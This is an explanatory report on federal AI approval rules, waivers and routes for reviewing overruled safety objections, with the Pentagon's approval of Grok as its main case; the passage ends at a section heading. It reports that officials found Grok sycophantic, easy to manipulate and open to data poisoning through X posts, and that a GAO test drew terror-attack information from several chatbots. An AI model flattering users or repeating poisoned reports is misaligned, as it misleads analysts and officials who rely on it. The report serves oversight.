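# Forcing review of a government AI deployment after safety objections are overruled

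## How government AI systems are approved and what counts as review

Before a US federal agency uses an AI system, its staff test the system, document the risks and send the file to an official who decides whether to go ahead. Sometimes the testers, or the agency's security and privacy specialists, object that the system is not safe enough and the official approves it anyway, as the Pentagon did with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. An *overruled objection* is a documented safety concern that reached an official who had the authority to act on it but went ahead.

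That official's decision is not always final. Agencies have waiver rules and dissent procedures, federal law protects employees who report dangers through certain channels, and watchdogs, congressional committees and judges can all re-examine a decision. Some of these routes require an agency to answer by a fixed date, others produce a report long after launch, and few can shut a system down.

Agencies will face many more such decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282, and more than half of the 282 had not yet reached the testing stage. The count omits the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory. Pressure to move quickly is also rising. *Trump memo pushes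 national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a presidential directive to that effect in June 2026.

### From purchase to launch

Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), both dated April 3, 2025, set most of the approval rules. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* covers buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* covers using it. As of June 24, 2026, OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement for either. Neither covers AI in a "national security system", a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and military command systems, so much military AI comes under separate policy.

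Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot that tells people which payments they qualify for and helps them apply. (The agency and the chatbot are invented.)

To buy the chatbot, the agency convenes a team from offices such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and legal. The team lists likely risks and makes an initial judgment about whether the chatbot will be *high-impact AI*, OMB's category for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions affecting rights or safety. Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the competing products as far as practical. The contract must let the agency keep testing afterwards, and the vendor should not have access to the test data. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added a contract term for language models and a duty to give staff a way to report outputs that breach those principles.

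Actual purchases are less orderly than the formal process. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO reviewed 13 of them, with contracts running up to February 2025, just before the OMB memoranda. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found they could not require the vendor to test it after the award. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, received a chatbot it had not requested when a vendor added one to maintenance software.

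**Classification.** OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits. The program office can rebut the presumption by sending a written determination to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the executive each agency must name to lead its AI work. Much depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. OMB also presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) described guidance from the government's personnel agency that AI support for evaluating applicants probably falls outside the category.

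**Testing and risk acceptance.** For high-impact AI, the agency must test the system before launch and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who then signs the *risk acceptance*, a statement that the agency tolerates a known risk for the sake of the mission. Small, short pilots can skip most of these steps if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and a waiver can lift individual requirements.

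Say the test team asks the chatbot 400 questions with known answers. It gets 52 wrong, most of them about disability payments, and the team recommends against launch.

**Security authorization.** The chatbot also needs an authorization to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, describes the roles in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control assessors check the safeguards and report weaknesses. The system owner, roughly the project's manager, fixes what they can and assembles the file. The *authorizing official* then approves or denies operation, and nobody else in the organization can accept the security and privacy risk.

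OMB keeps this authorization separate from the AI risk acceptance. The chatbot could therefore be well defended against hackers and have a valid authorization, but still give one applicant in eight the wrong answer.

After launch, the agency monitors the system's performance. The agency itself judges whether a high-impact system complies with OMB's minimum practices, and it must safely discontinue any that does not.

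### Who advises and who signs

| Role | Part in the decision | Can this person stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Test team | Reports results and recommends | No |
| Independent reviewer | Comments on the impact assessment | No |
| Control assessor | Reports security and privacy weaknesses | No |
| Senior privacy official | Must approve the privacy plan before authorization | In effect yes, but only over personal data |
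| Chief AI Officer | Certifies pilots, grants waivers, can classify a system as high-impact | Only indirectly, by refusing one of these |
| Official accepting the AI risk | Signs the risk acceptance | Yes |
| Authorizing official | Signs the security authorization | Yes |

Most people whose job is to find safety problems are in the top half of that table, by design. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept AI risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the result the system is meant to deliver. NIST similarly says that authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the operation that depends on it. The reasoning seems to be that an official who must answer for a benefits backlog will weigh the harm of delay as well as the harm of a bad launch, while a tester with a veto would have little reason to approve a system. Delay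 is a real problem, and senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award.

The person best placed to weigh both sides also has the most to gain from launching. NIST warns in a footnote that authorizing officials may have a narrow view and may not fully understand the risks they are accepting for the whole organization. It bars them from also being the owner of the system they authorize. But they decide how independent the assessors must be, and the head of the program that will use the system may serve as authorizing official. The same executive could plausibly sign both the security authorization and the AI risk acceptance.

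The Chief AI Officer has some real powers and seems like a natural counterweight, but OMB makes this person responsible for both overseeing compliance and championing AI within the agency. The officer also serves as "senior advisor" to the agency head. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes the same pairing of compliance and promotion. A White House fact sheet quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk emphasized promotion, recasting Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

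People in advisory roles are also limited because OMB requires a test before launch but sets no passing score. It refers to AI performing at an "appropriate level" and leaves agencies to define that level. If the paperwork is complete, a test team can therefore show that a chatbot is wrong 13 percent of the time without showing that anyone has broken a rule. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired at deputy-secretary level. A determined objector might get a hearing there, but OMB's memorandum contains no procedure for requesting one.

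### Objections that nobody heard

FEMA used an AI model to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Staff found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor. According to GAO, they did not document any of this, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months.

This was a failure of communication. No one put the warning in writing, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that a senior official considered it and rejected it. Better record-keeping might well have fixed the problem, since the outcome could have been different if the official who renewed the contract had seen the warning on paper.

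An overruled objection is harder to deal with than an unheard one because the signing official has already read the warning, and sending it again is unlikely to help. Either someone else has to review the decision, or the objector has to bring new facts. OMB's rule that the independent reviewer's comments must reach the official helps mainly with unheard objections, since the official has no duty to answer the comments. But the rule does leave a document in the file that outside investigators will want.

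### Review and remedy

A *review* is a fresh examination of the decision by someone other than the person who made it. A *remedy* is a change that follows from a review, such as a halt, a new safeguard or compensation for people who were harmed. A review can conclude that the official was right, or find serious fault without leading to any change, so an investigation is not a success just because it took place.

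GAO's purchasing audit shows that an outside review can find weaknesses without stopping a system. The auditors examined 13 AI purchases in depth and described several with weak testing or weak contracts. They made one recommendation to each of four agencies, all about collecting lessons from past purchases, and every agency agreed. No system was stopped as a result, and GAO had not recommended stopping any. The FEMA damage model was out of use by February 2026, two months before the audit came out, but GAO does not credit its own work for that.

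Agencies also stop using systems without any review. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials did not write down any lessons from it. So when an agency withdraws a system, that is weak evidence that an objection or investigation worked.

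### The outside institutions

An inspector general (IG) is a statutory watchdog inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. IGs can publish damaging findings but cannot order an agency to switch a system off.

GAO audits agencies from outside, often because members of Congress have asked it to. It ends its reports with recommendations, which agencies can decline.

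Civil servants can disclose wrongdoing or danger to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent federal agency. If OSC finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is true, it can require the head of the agency concerned to investigate and report back.

Congressional committees oversee the agencies in their field and can request documents, call witnesses and issue subpoenas. A committee cannot halt a deployment on its own, but Congress can by passing a law or withholding funding.

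### Six questions to ask of any mechanism

1. **Who can start it?** A route that only the agency head can open is of little use to a tester.
2. **Must anyone respond?** Many channels let an employee send a concern without obliging anybody to answer it.
3. **By what deadline?** A review that arrives after the harm can still bring compensation, but it cannot prevent anything.
4. **With what access to records?** A reviewer who sees only the agency's summary will tend to reach the agency's conclusion.
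5. **Can it halt the system?** Some mechanisms can do this directly, some only by triggering another rule, and most cannot.
6. **Who can remove the reviewer?** If the answer is the official under review, or that official's boss, the findings deserve more suspicion.

The head of the benefits program has read the test team's report on the chatbot and decided to launch it. She has signed a determination that the chatbot is not high-impact, reasoning that human caseworkers make the final decision on every claim. Her determination means the chatbot needs no impact assessment or independent reviewer. The testers now ask the Chief AI Officer to reopen it, which OMB allows "at any time".

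Only the Chief AI Officer can start this review. The testers can ask for it, but they have no right to an answer and there is no deadline for one. Access to records is probably good, since the determination has to go to the Chief AI Officer in writing and the agency already has the test report. The testers also have a decent argument that the system is high-impact, because OMB states that a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

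The review can halt the chatbot, but the halt may be temporary. If the Chief AI Officer reclassifies the chatbot, OMB's minimum practices apply, and the agency must discontinue it while it fails to meet them. This could happen quickly. But the program head can then complete the impact assessment, read the independent reviewer's comments, sign the risk acceptance and relaunch the chatbot with the same 52 wrong answers. The agency head also appoints the Chief AI Officer and can replace them, and OMB asks only to be notified within 30 days.

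By contrast, neither the program head nor her boss could dismiss GAO auditors, but the testers could not summon them, and the auditors would have no power to stop anything. The purchasing audit, which two senators requested, ran from October 2024 to April 2026. On that timetable, the chatbot would be answering applicants for about eighteen months before anyone read the findings.

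## The Pentagon's approval of Grok over internal warnings

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use Grok on its classified networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect those networks, had already found security problems in Grok that it did not find in other models. Testers at the General Services Administration (GSA) thought Grok was too easy to manipulate, and the Pentagon's head of responsible AI wrote memos warning about its safety.

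Press releases, a signed strategy and a sworn statement document the approvals. The warnings are much harder to check because the NSA's review is classified and the other warnings were internal. Most of what the public knows about them comes from "Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot", a Wall Street Journal article published on February 27, 2026, that relied heavily on unnamed officials. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the article in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which her office released in March (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

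### The NSA review and the first contract

The NSA reviewed Grok in 2024 and, according to the Journal, found "particular security concerns" that other models did not raise. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of press coverage, adds that the NSA rated Grok a higher security risk than Anthropic's Claude.

A finding that Grok was worse than a competitor is a reason to buy the competitor. A finding that it had weaknesses would mean little on its own, because people can manipulate any large language model to some degree. But xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025, and the NSA's result may not hold for either.

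xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million on July 14, 2025. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won awards the same day. A department representative told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to broaden the military's use and experience of the most advanced models. Only days earlier, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, Musk's social network.

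It is unclear how xAI came to be in this group. Warren cites an NBC News report in which a former defense employee described the company as a late addition. The report also said that xAI lacked the track record that usually wins such contracts. If the employee is right, the Pentagon's AI office first planned its set of suppliers without xAI. But this is one person's account, and being added late doesn't mean xAI was a poor choice.

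### GSA sells Grok, then warns about it

GSA's position on Grok changed several times. After the antisemitic posts, WIRED reported that GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI. GSA replied in a statement published by FedScoop that a model's absence was not "a final determination". According to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, WIRED then obtained an internal email in which GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's list of approved products as soon as possible.

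By September 2025, GSA was offering Grok to every federal agency at 42 cents per organization for 18 months (GSA, 2025). Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal* reports that GSA's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 beforehand and found Grok 4 suitable under the agency's guidelines. But Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reports that GSA did not put Grok on USAi, its platform where federal staff try out different models, because safety testing was still going on.

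Senators asked Ed Forst, the nominee to run GSA, about the deal at his confirmation hearing. He promised to learn how the agency had selected Grok and correct anything incomplete in the process, but he would not commit to a pause, according to FedScoop's *GSA nominee open to reviewing Grok AI selection process*.

The testers' concerns reached Forst after he took over. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* relays the Journal's reporting that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users, and too open to manipulation. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* adds that officials saw a possible conflict with government ethics standards. Sycophancy is a hazard in intelligence work because an analyst who suspects that a convoy is carrying missiles, and asks the chatbot to check,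 may get agreement even if she is wrong.

People who had reviewed Grok in government also told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. When the Pentagon first agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal for staff, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised users "real-time global insights" from X. This planned feature made data poisoning more worrying because anyone can post on X, so a foreign intelligence service could try to plant false reports there for Grok to repeat.

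Forst took his concerns to the White House. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, then called xAI, which told her that it ran a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes, according to Particle.news. The response to Forst's warning therefore came from the vendor. The point about a separate platform has some force, since Grok's most notorious failures happened on the public version, but the promise of fixes implies that there were safety problems.

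GSA's favorable result in 2025 and its later warning may both be right. A model can meet an agency's minimum standard and still be easier to manipulate than its rivals, and the later tests may have been harder. But anyone who cites GSA's warning about Grok should mention that GSA's safety team had earlier cleared the model.

### Hegseth's argument for speed

On January 9, 2026, before it made the classified agreement, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth (Department of War, 2026). Its most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what the people responsible for it intend.

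Hegseth's reasoning is roughly that military AI is a race, and that commercial models improve so fast that a military using one from last year is at a disadvantage. In his view, the quickest way to find a model's faults is to give it to its users, collect their feedback within days and update it, so slow approval leaves the military less capable now and means it learns less later. He therefore wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told the Pentagon's AI office to track how quickly its main projects deploy. He also wanted to remove "blockers" in security authorization, testing and certification.

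Three days later, Hegseth announced at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would join GenAI.mil within the month. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as AI that is objectively truthful and that the department uses securely and lawfully. Data poisoning would count as a failure even under that definition, since a poisoned model is neither truthful nor secure.

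The speech came amid an international outcry over sexualized deepfakes that Grok had made of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about these problems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). In a February letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked whether anyone had compared Grok with its rivals.

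Hegseth's argument is strong against a process that takes a year to approve each model, but it is a weaker answer to the warnings about Grok. Those warnings mostly compared Grok unfavorably with other models, so the Pentagon could have moved quickly with a different one.

The main question is probably whether the Pentagon really had that option in February 2026. Claude was then the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, and the Pentagon was threatening to drop it because Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating. If the Pentagon had dropped Claude without a replacement, staff would have lost a tool they already relied on. This seems to be the best argument for approving Grok when the Pentagon did. How much it excuses the approval depends on whether the Pentagon had to force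 the dispute with Anthropic before it had another supplier ready.

Learning from users is the other difficulty. Soldiers will notice if a chatbot invents a regulation or crashes in the middle of a report. They are much less likely to notice a poisoned answer, which an adversary has designed to look right, and they may even give a sycophantic answer good feedback. Specialist testing is most useful for finding poisoned and sycophantic answers. Hegseth also doesn't estimate either of the two risks he compares, so an official who disagrees about Grok has no figures to dispute.

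### The classified agreement and Johnson's departure

On February 23, a defense official confirmed the agreement on classified use to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). The agreement covers systems used for intelligence, weapons development and battlefield operations. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" condition that Anthropic rejected. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the condition to DefenseScoop, saying the department would follow existing law and its suppliers would not write its rules.

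Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* says that officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude and admitted that the replacement would be difficult. Several agencies had meanwhile cut back their everyday use of Grok, according to Particle.news.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's Chief of Responsible AI, had left by the end of that month. According to his official biography, National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, his division wrote the department's policy on generative AI and ran its red teaming of the most advanced models, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails. The Journal reported that he circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and resigned partly because "safety and governance had become an afterthought". Warren asked Hegseth for a summary of Johnson's concerns but gives no detail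 of what the memos contained.

### Who had to respond

| Warning | Whom it reached | What that person had to do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA review, 2024 | Officials whom Warren's letter does not name | Whoever authorizes a classified system should weigh its security risks, but may accept them |
| GSA tests | Forst, who took the concerns to the White House, where Wiles called xAI | Forst was responsible for GSA's own contracts and had no say over the Pentagon's. OMB's memoranda gave Wiles no duty to act |
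| Responsible AI memos | Colleagues inside the Pentagon, also unnamed in the letter | Hegseth's strategy did not require anyone to answer |

An article in Lawfare argued that federal policy requires agencies to reassess an AI system that presents serious risks, even after approving it. This reading is reasonable for a civilian agency that bought Grok through GSA, but it offers little help to an objector working on a classified network, where OMB's AI rules do not apply.

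The GSA warning comes closest to an overruled objection, because testers had made their findings, the head of their agency passed on the concerns, and the White House could have told the Pentagon to wait. The officials who approved Grok in February may not have personally read any of the warnings. There is less doubt about what officials knew after March 15, when Warren listed all three warnings in a letter to Hegseth.

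### Wider use

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX first, and a July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) notes that SpaceX by then included xAI. The others were OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the rest, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon said that having a range of suppliers would keep it from depending on any one. That is a sensible reason to have several models, but it also means the department needed Grok less than it had in February.

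Government lawyers nevertheless told a court in June that Grok was hard to replace. The administration wanted the court to dismiss a lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP against xAI over alleged pollution from a data center near Memphis. In a memo quoted by Gizmodo, the government called Grok one of only three models able to support critical missions on both Secret and Top Secret networks.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest official account of Grok's uses in a sworn statement. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reports that he listed military planning, writing and combining reports, forecasting logistics needs, analyzing how an adversary has positioned its forces, managing personnel and tracking medical supplies. Stanley also credited Grok with making the strikes on Iran more efficient, in which US forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets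 within 96 hours.

Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes Stanley as saying that Maven Smart Systems, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, made those strikes possible. Grok is one component of Maven, though some news reports credited Grok itself. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* adds that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. Stanley's statement is good evidence that the military used Grok in combat, but poor evidence on the warnings, because the number of targets struck in four days shows speed, not whether they were the right targets. Stanley was also writing to protect the data center.

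Grok arrived on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, seven months later than Hegseth had promised, though staff had been able to use it on some other unclassified systems since at least February. The warnings may not explain the delay. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, which the Pentagon had also promised months earlier, launched on the same day.

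In its launch announcement, the Department of War called Grok "top-tier" and suggested using it for market research and supply chains. It did not mention the feed from X, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon dropped the idea. The department also said that Grok is accredited for sensitive but unclassified information. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that this accreditation concerns the data a tool may handle, not the accuracy of its answers.

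### Outside scrutiny in late 2026

On October 29, 2026, FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported that the senior minority members of two House committees had asked for a closed-door briefing on military AI, including vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards. Their request did not open a review of the Grok decision in either committee.

GAO has since tested Grok and three other chatbots. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported on November 19 that all four gave GAO information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. The result helps the Pentagon's case a little, since the alternatives to Grok failed the same test. But the test did not cover how the Pentagon came to approve Grok, and its results don't show whether Grok is easier to poison than Claude.

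## Waivers and risk acceptance inside the agency

The Pentagon has not published any document in which an official acknowledges the warnings about Grok and explains why the department went ahead. A civilian agency would have had to write some of this down. *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), the OMB memorandum on using AI, requires officials to get a waiver before skipping a safeguard on a high-impact system, and requires someone to sign for the remaining risk. Neither document is likely to stop a deployment, but each records who was responsible for the decision, which gives a later investigator a starting point.

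The memorandum, usually called M-25-21, does not appear to have been amended. President Trump cited it as a model in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026), a directive on military and intelligence AI. In August, FedScoop reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was advising departments on how to apply M-25-21.

### Deciding that a system is not high-impact

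The safeguards in M-25-21 depend on the high-impact label. OMB applies it to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" in any of six areas, such as civil rights, access to government services, and health and safety. It also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, from medical diagnosis to facial matching by law enforcement. If an official rebuts the presumption, the agency must publish a summary of the reasons, but OMB doesn't ask for any paperwork for a use that is not on the list.

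OPM's August guidance shows how much discretion the term "principal basis" leaves agencies. OPM says AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data behind it, evaluates its logic and then adopts it. The official's own reasoning has to justify the decision, so having a human in the process is not enough. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies had too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, yet the safeguards don't apply to it.

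OPM's test is fairly demanding if officials apply it as written. But suppose a manager receives 300 applications and reads only the 40 that the AI ranks highest. Her own review justifies her choice among those 40, but she rejects the other 260 based only on the AI's ranking.

The benefits chatbot has a similar problem. The program head's determination relies on caseworkers to catch mistakes, but if the chatbot wrongly tells someone she doesn't qualify, she may never file a claim for them to review. The determination looks weak even on OPM's reading, and the testers could say so to the Chief AI Officer.

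### What a waiver requires

OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The agency must complete an impact assessment, test the system, monitor it after launch, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. Where "appropriate," it must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public send feedback.

Only the Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer can grant a waiver only if following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the determination in writing and base it on a risk assessment of the specific system in its setting, so a single waiver for all of an agency's chatbots would not qualify.

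The officer must send OMB the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary, as far as the law allows, or states publicly that it has no active waivers. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if the system's use changes significantly. The officer can revoke the waiver at any time.

The second ground is broad, because a program head with a large backlog could describe almost any delay as an impediment to critical operations. Agencies can set a stricter standard for themselves. The National Law Review notes that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

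A waiver excuses a missing step, though, and overruled objections are usually about a bad result. The chatbot's testers did their work, so the program head can launch without a waiver once she completes the remaining steps, whatever the tests found. Her signed risk acceptance goes into a file that OMB does not require the agency to publish. She can read the test results and overrule the testers without reporting to OMB or the public, which she would have to do if she had skipped the testing.

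The testers' best argument probably rests on another part of M-25-21, where OMB tells agencies to stop using a high-impact system "if proper risk mitigation is not possible". This instruction applies even when the paperwork is complete, but the agency decides what counts as proper mitigation.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

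Agencies seem to have taken some systems out of use because of the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

Other agencies kept high-impact systems running without meeting every requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still listed one such system as deployed. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review, the step most likely to preserve a staff objection. OMB can ask agencies for evidence of compliance, but the memorandum contains no penalty for leaving a non-compliant system running.

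The EPA decided that a records management tool was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant does not obviously threaten anyone's rights, but they also removed the duty to comply just as it came due.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its article. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Its agents can use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person and search for a biometric match. Nobody could tell from the public record whether the department had applied the safeguards to the app, waived them, or done neither.

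FedScoop described only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement did not apply to it anyway. FedScoop called the department "one of the only agencies" with a waiver, so a few others may have one too. There seems to be no published government-wide total.

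A low number of waivers is poor evidence that agencies are following the rules, because an official who wants to avoid a safeguard can reclassify the system instead. Unlike a waiver, reclassification doesn't require a report to OMB within 30 days or a new certification every year. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. An increase might be a good sign if waivers replaced doubtful classifications.

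### National security systems

Besides excluding national security systems, M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from its high-impact rules, even for their ordinary office software.

OMB's safeguards exempt national security systems, not the Pentagon as a whole. The legal definition of a national security system includes classified systems but generally leaves out unclassified ones used for routine business such as payroll and personnel management. Grok on GenAI.mil handles unclassified information, so if a military office used it to screen job applicants, an objector could reasonably ask whether the safeguards applied. They would not apply on a classified network.

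The Biden administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 and a companion framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned some uses, set minimum practices for high-impact ones and allowed Chief AI Officers to grant waivers. Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026. That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, although he did not name it.

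The framework therefore seems to have been formally in force when the Pentagon agreed to put Grok on classified networks in February. An inspector general reviewing that decision could ask for the impact assessment or the waiver. If neither exists, the inspector general could establish that more easily than whether Grok was too dangerous to use.

Trump ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those networks, to issue a replacement policy within 90 days, by September 3. The policy was to follow M-25-21 as closely as appropriate, so it could restore something like the old waiver process. It is unclear whether they have issued it.

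Outside readers disagree about whether the memorandum made AI policy more or less cautious. The privacy group EPIC gives its view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw "a more cautious, custodial stance". Trump's requirement for rigorous testing and his call for reliable, controllable AI support Klare's reading. But the old guidance lapsed at once and its replacement was only promised, so EPIC's reading fits better for staff who want a written rule to cite.

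NSPM-11 has one strict exception process, for suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, which looks like a response to disputes such as the one with Anthropic. Another is that AI must be reliable and robust. In principle, staff could cite this policy against a vendor whose models kept failing tests, though Trump specified that the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

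### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Weapons have a separate rule, Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

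The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers consider whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and whether realistic testing shows that the weapon works as intended. Some defensive systems, such as supervised defenses against incoming missiles, don't need this review.

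In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the separate legal review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

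This duty is harder to escape than OMB's reporting rule because a statute imposes it and the people notified do not work for the president. It also applies to any successor to the directive. But the military may already have used the weapon by the time the notice arrives. A new directive could also make the duty meaningless by dropping the senior review, since there would be nothing left to waive.

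In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine combat veteran, asked Hegseth whether anyone had analyzed how the changes might endanger US troops. Gallego warned of friendly fire, and of adversaries manipulating hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version since, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

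It is hard to judge how well the review has worked. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, as DefenseScoop noted, and the notification law is too recent to show how often officials use the waiver.

The directive probably would not have applied to Grok, because Maven, the targeting software that includes Grok, helps people choose targets and does not attack on its own. Gallego also asked about this kind of software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Whoever defines the term largely decides whether there will be a review, as with "principal basis" at civilian agencies.

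### Removing barriers at the Pentagon

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy created a much wider waiver power. A "SWAT team" for removing barriers can waive requirements that no statute imposes.

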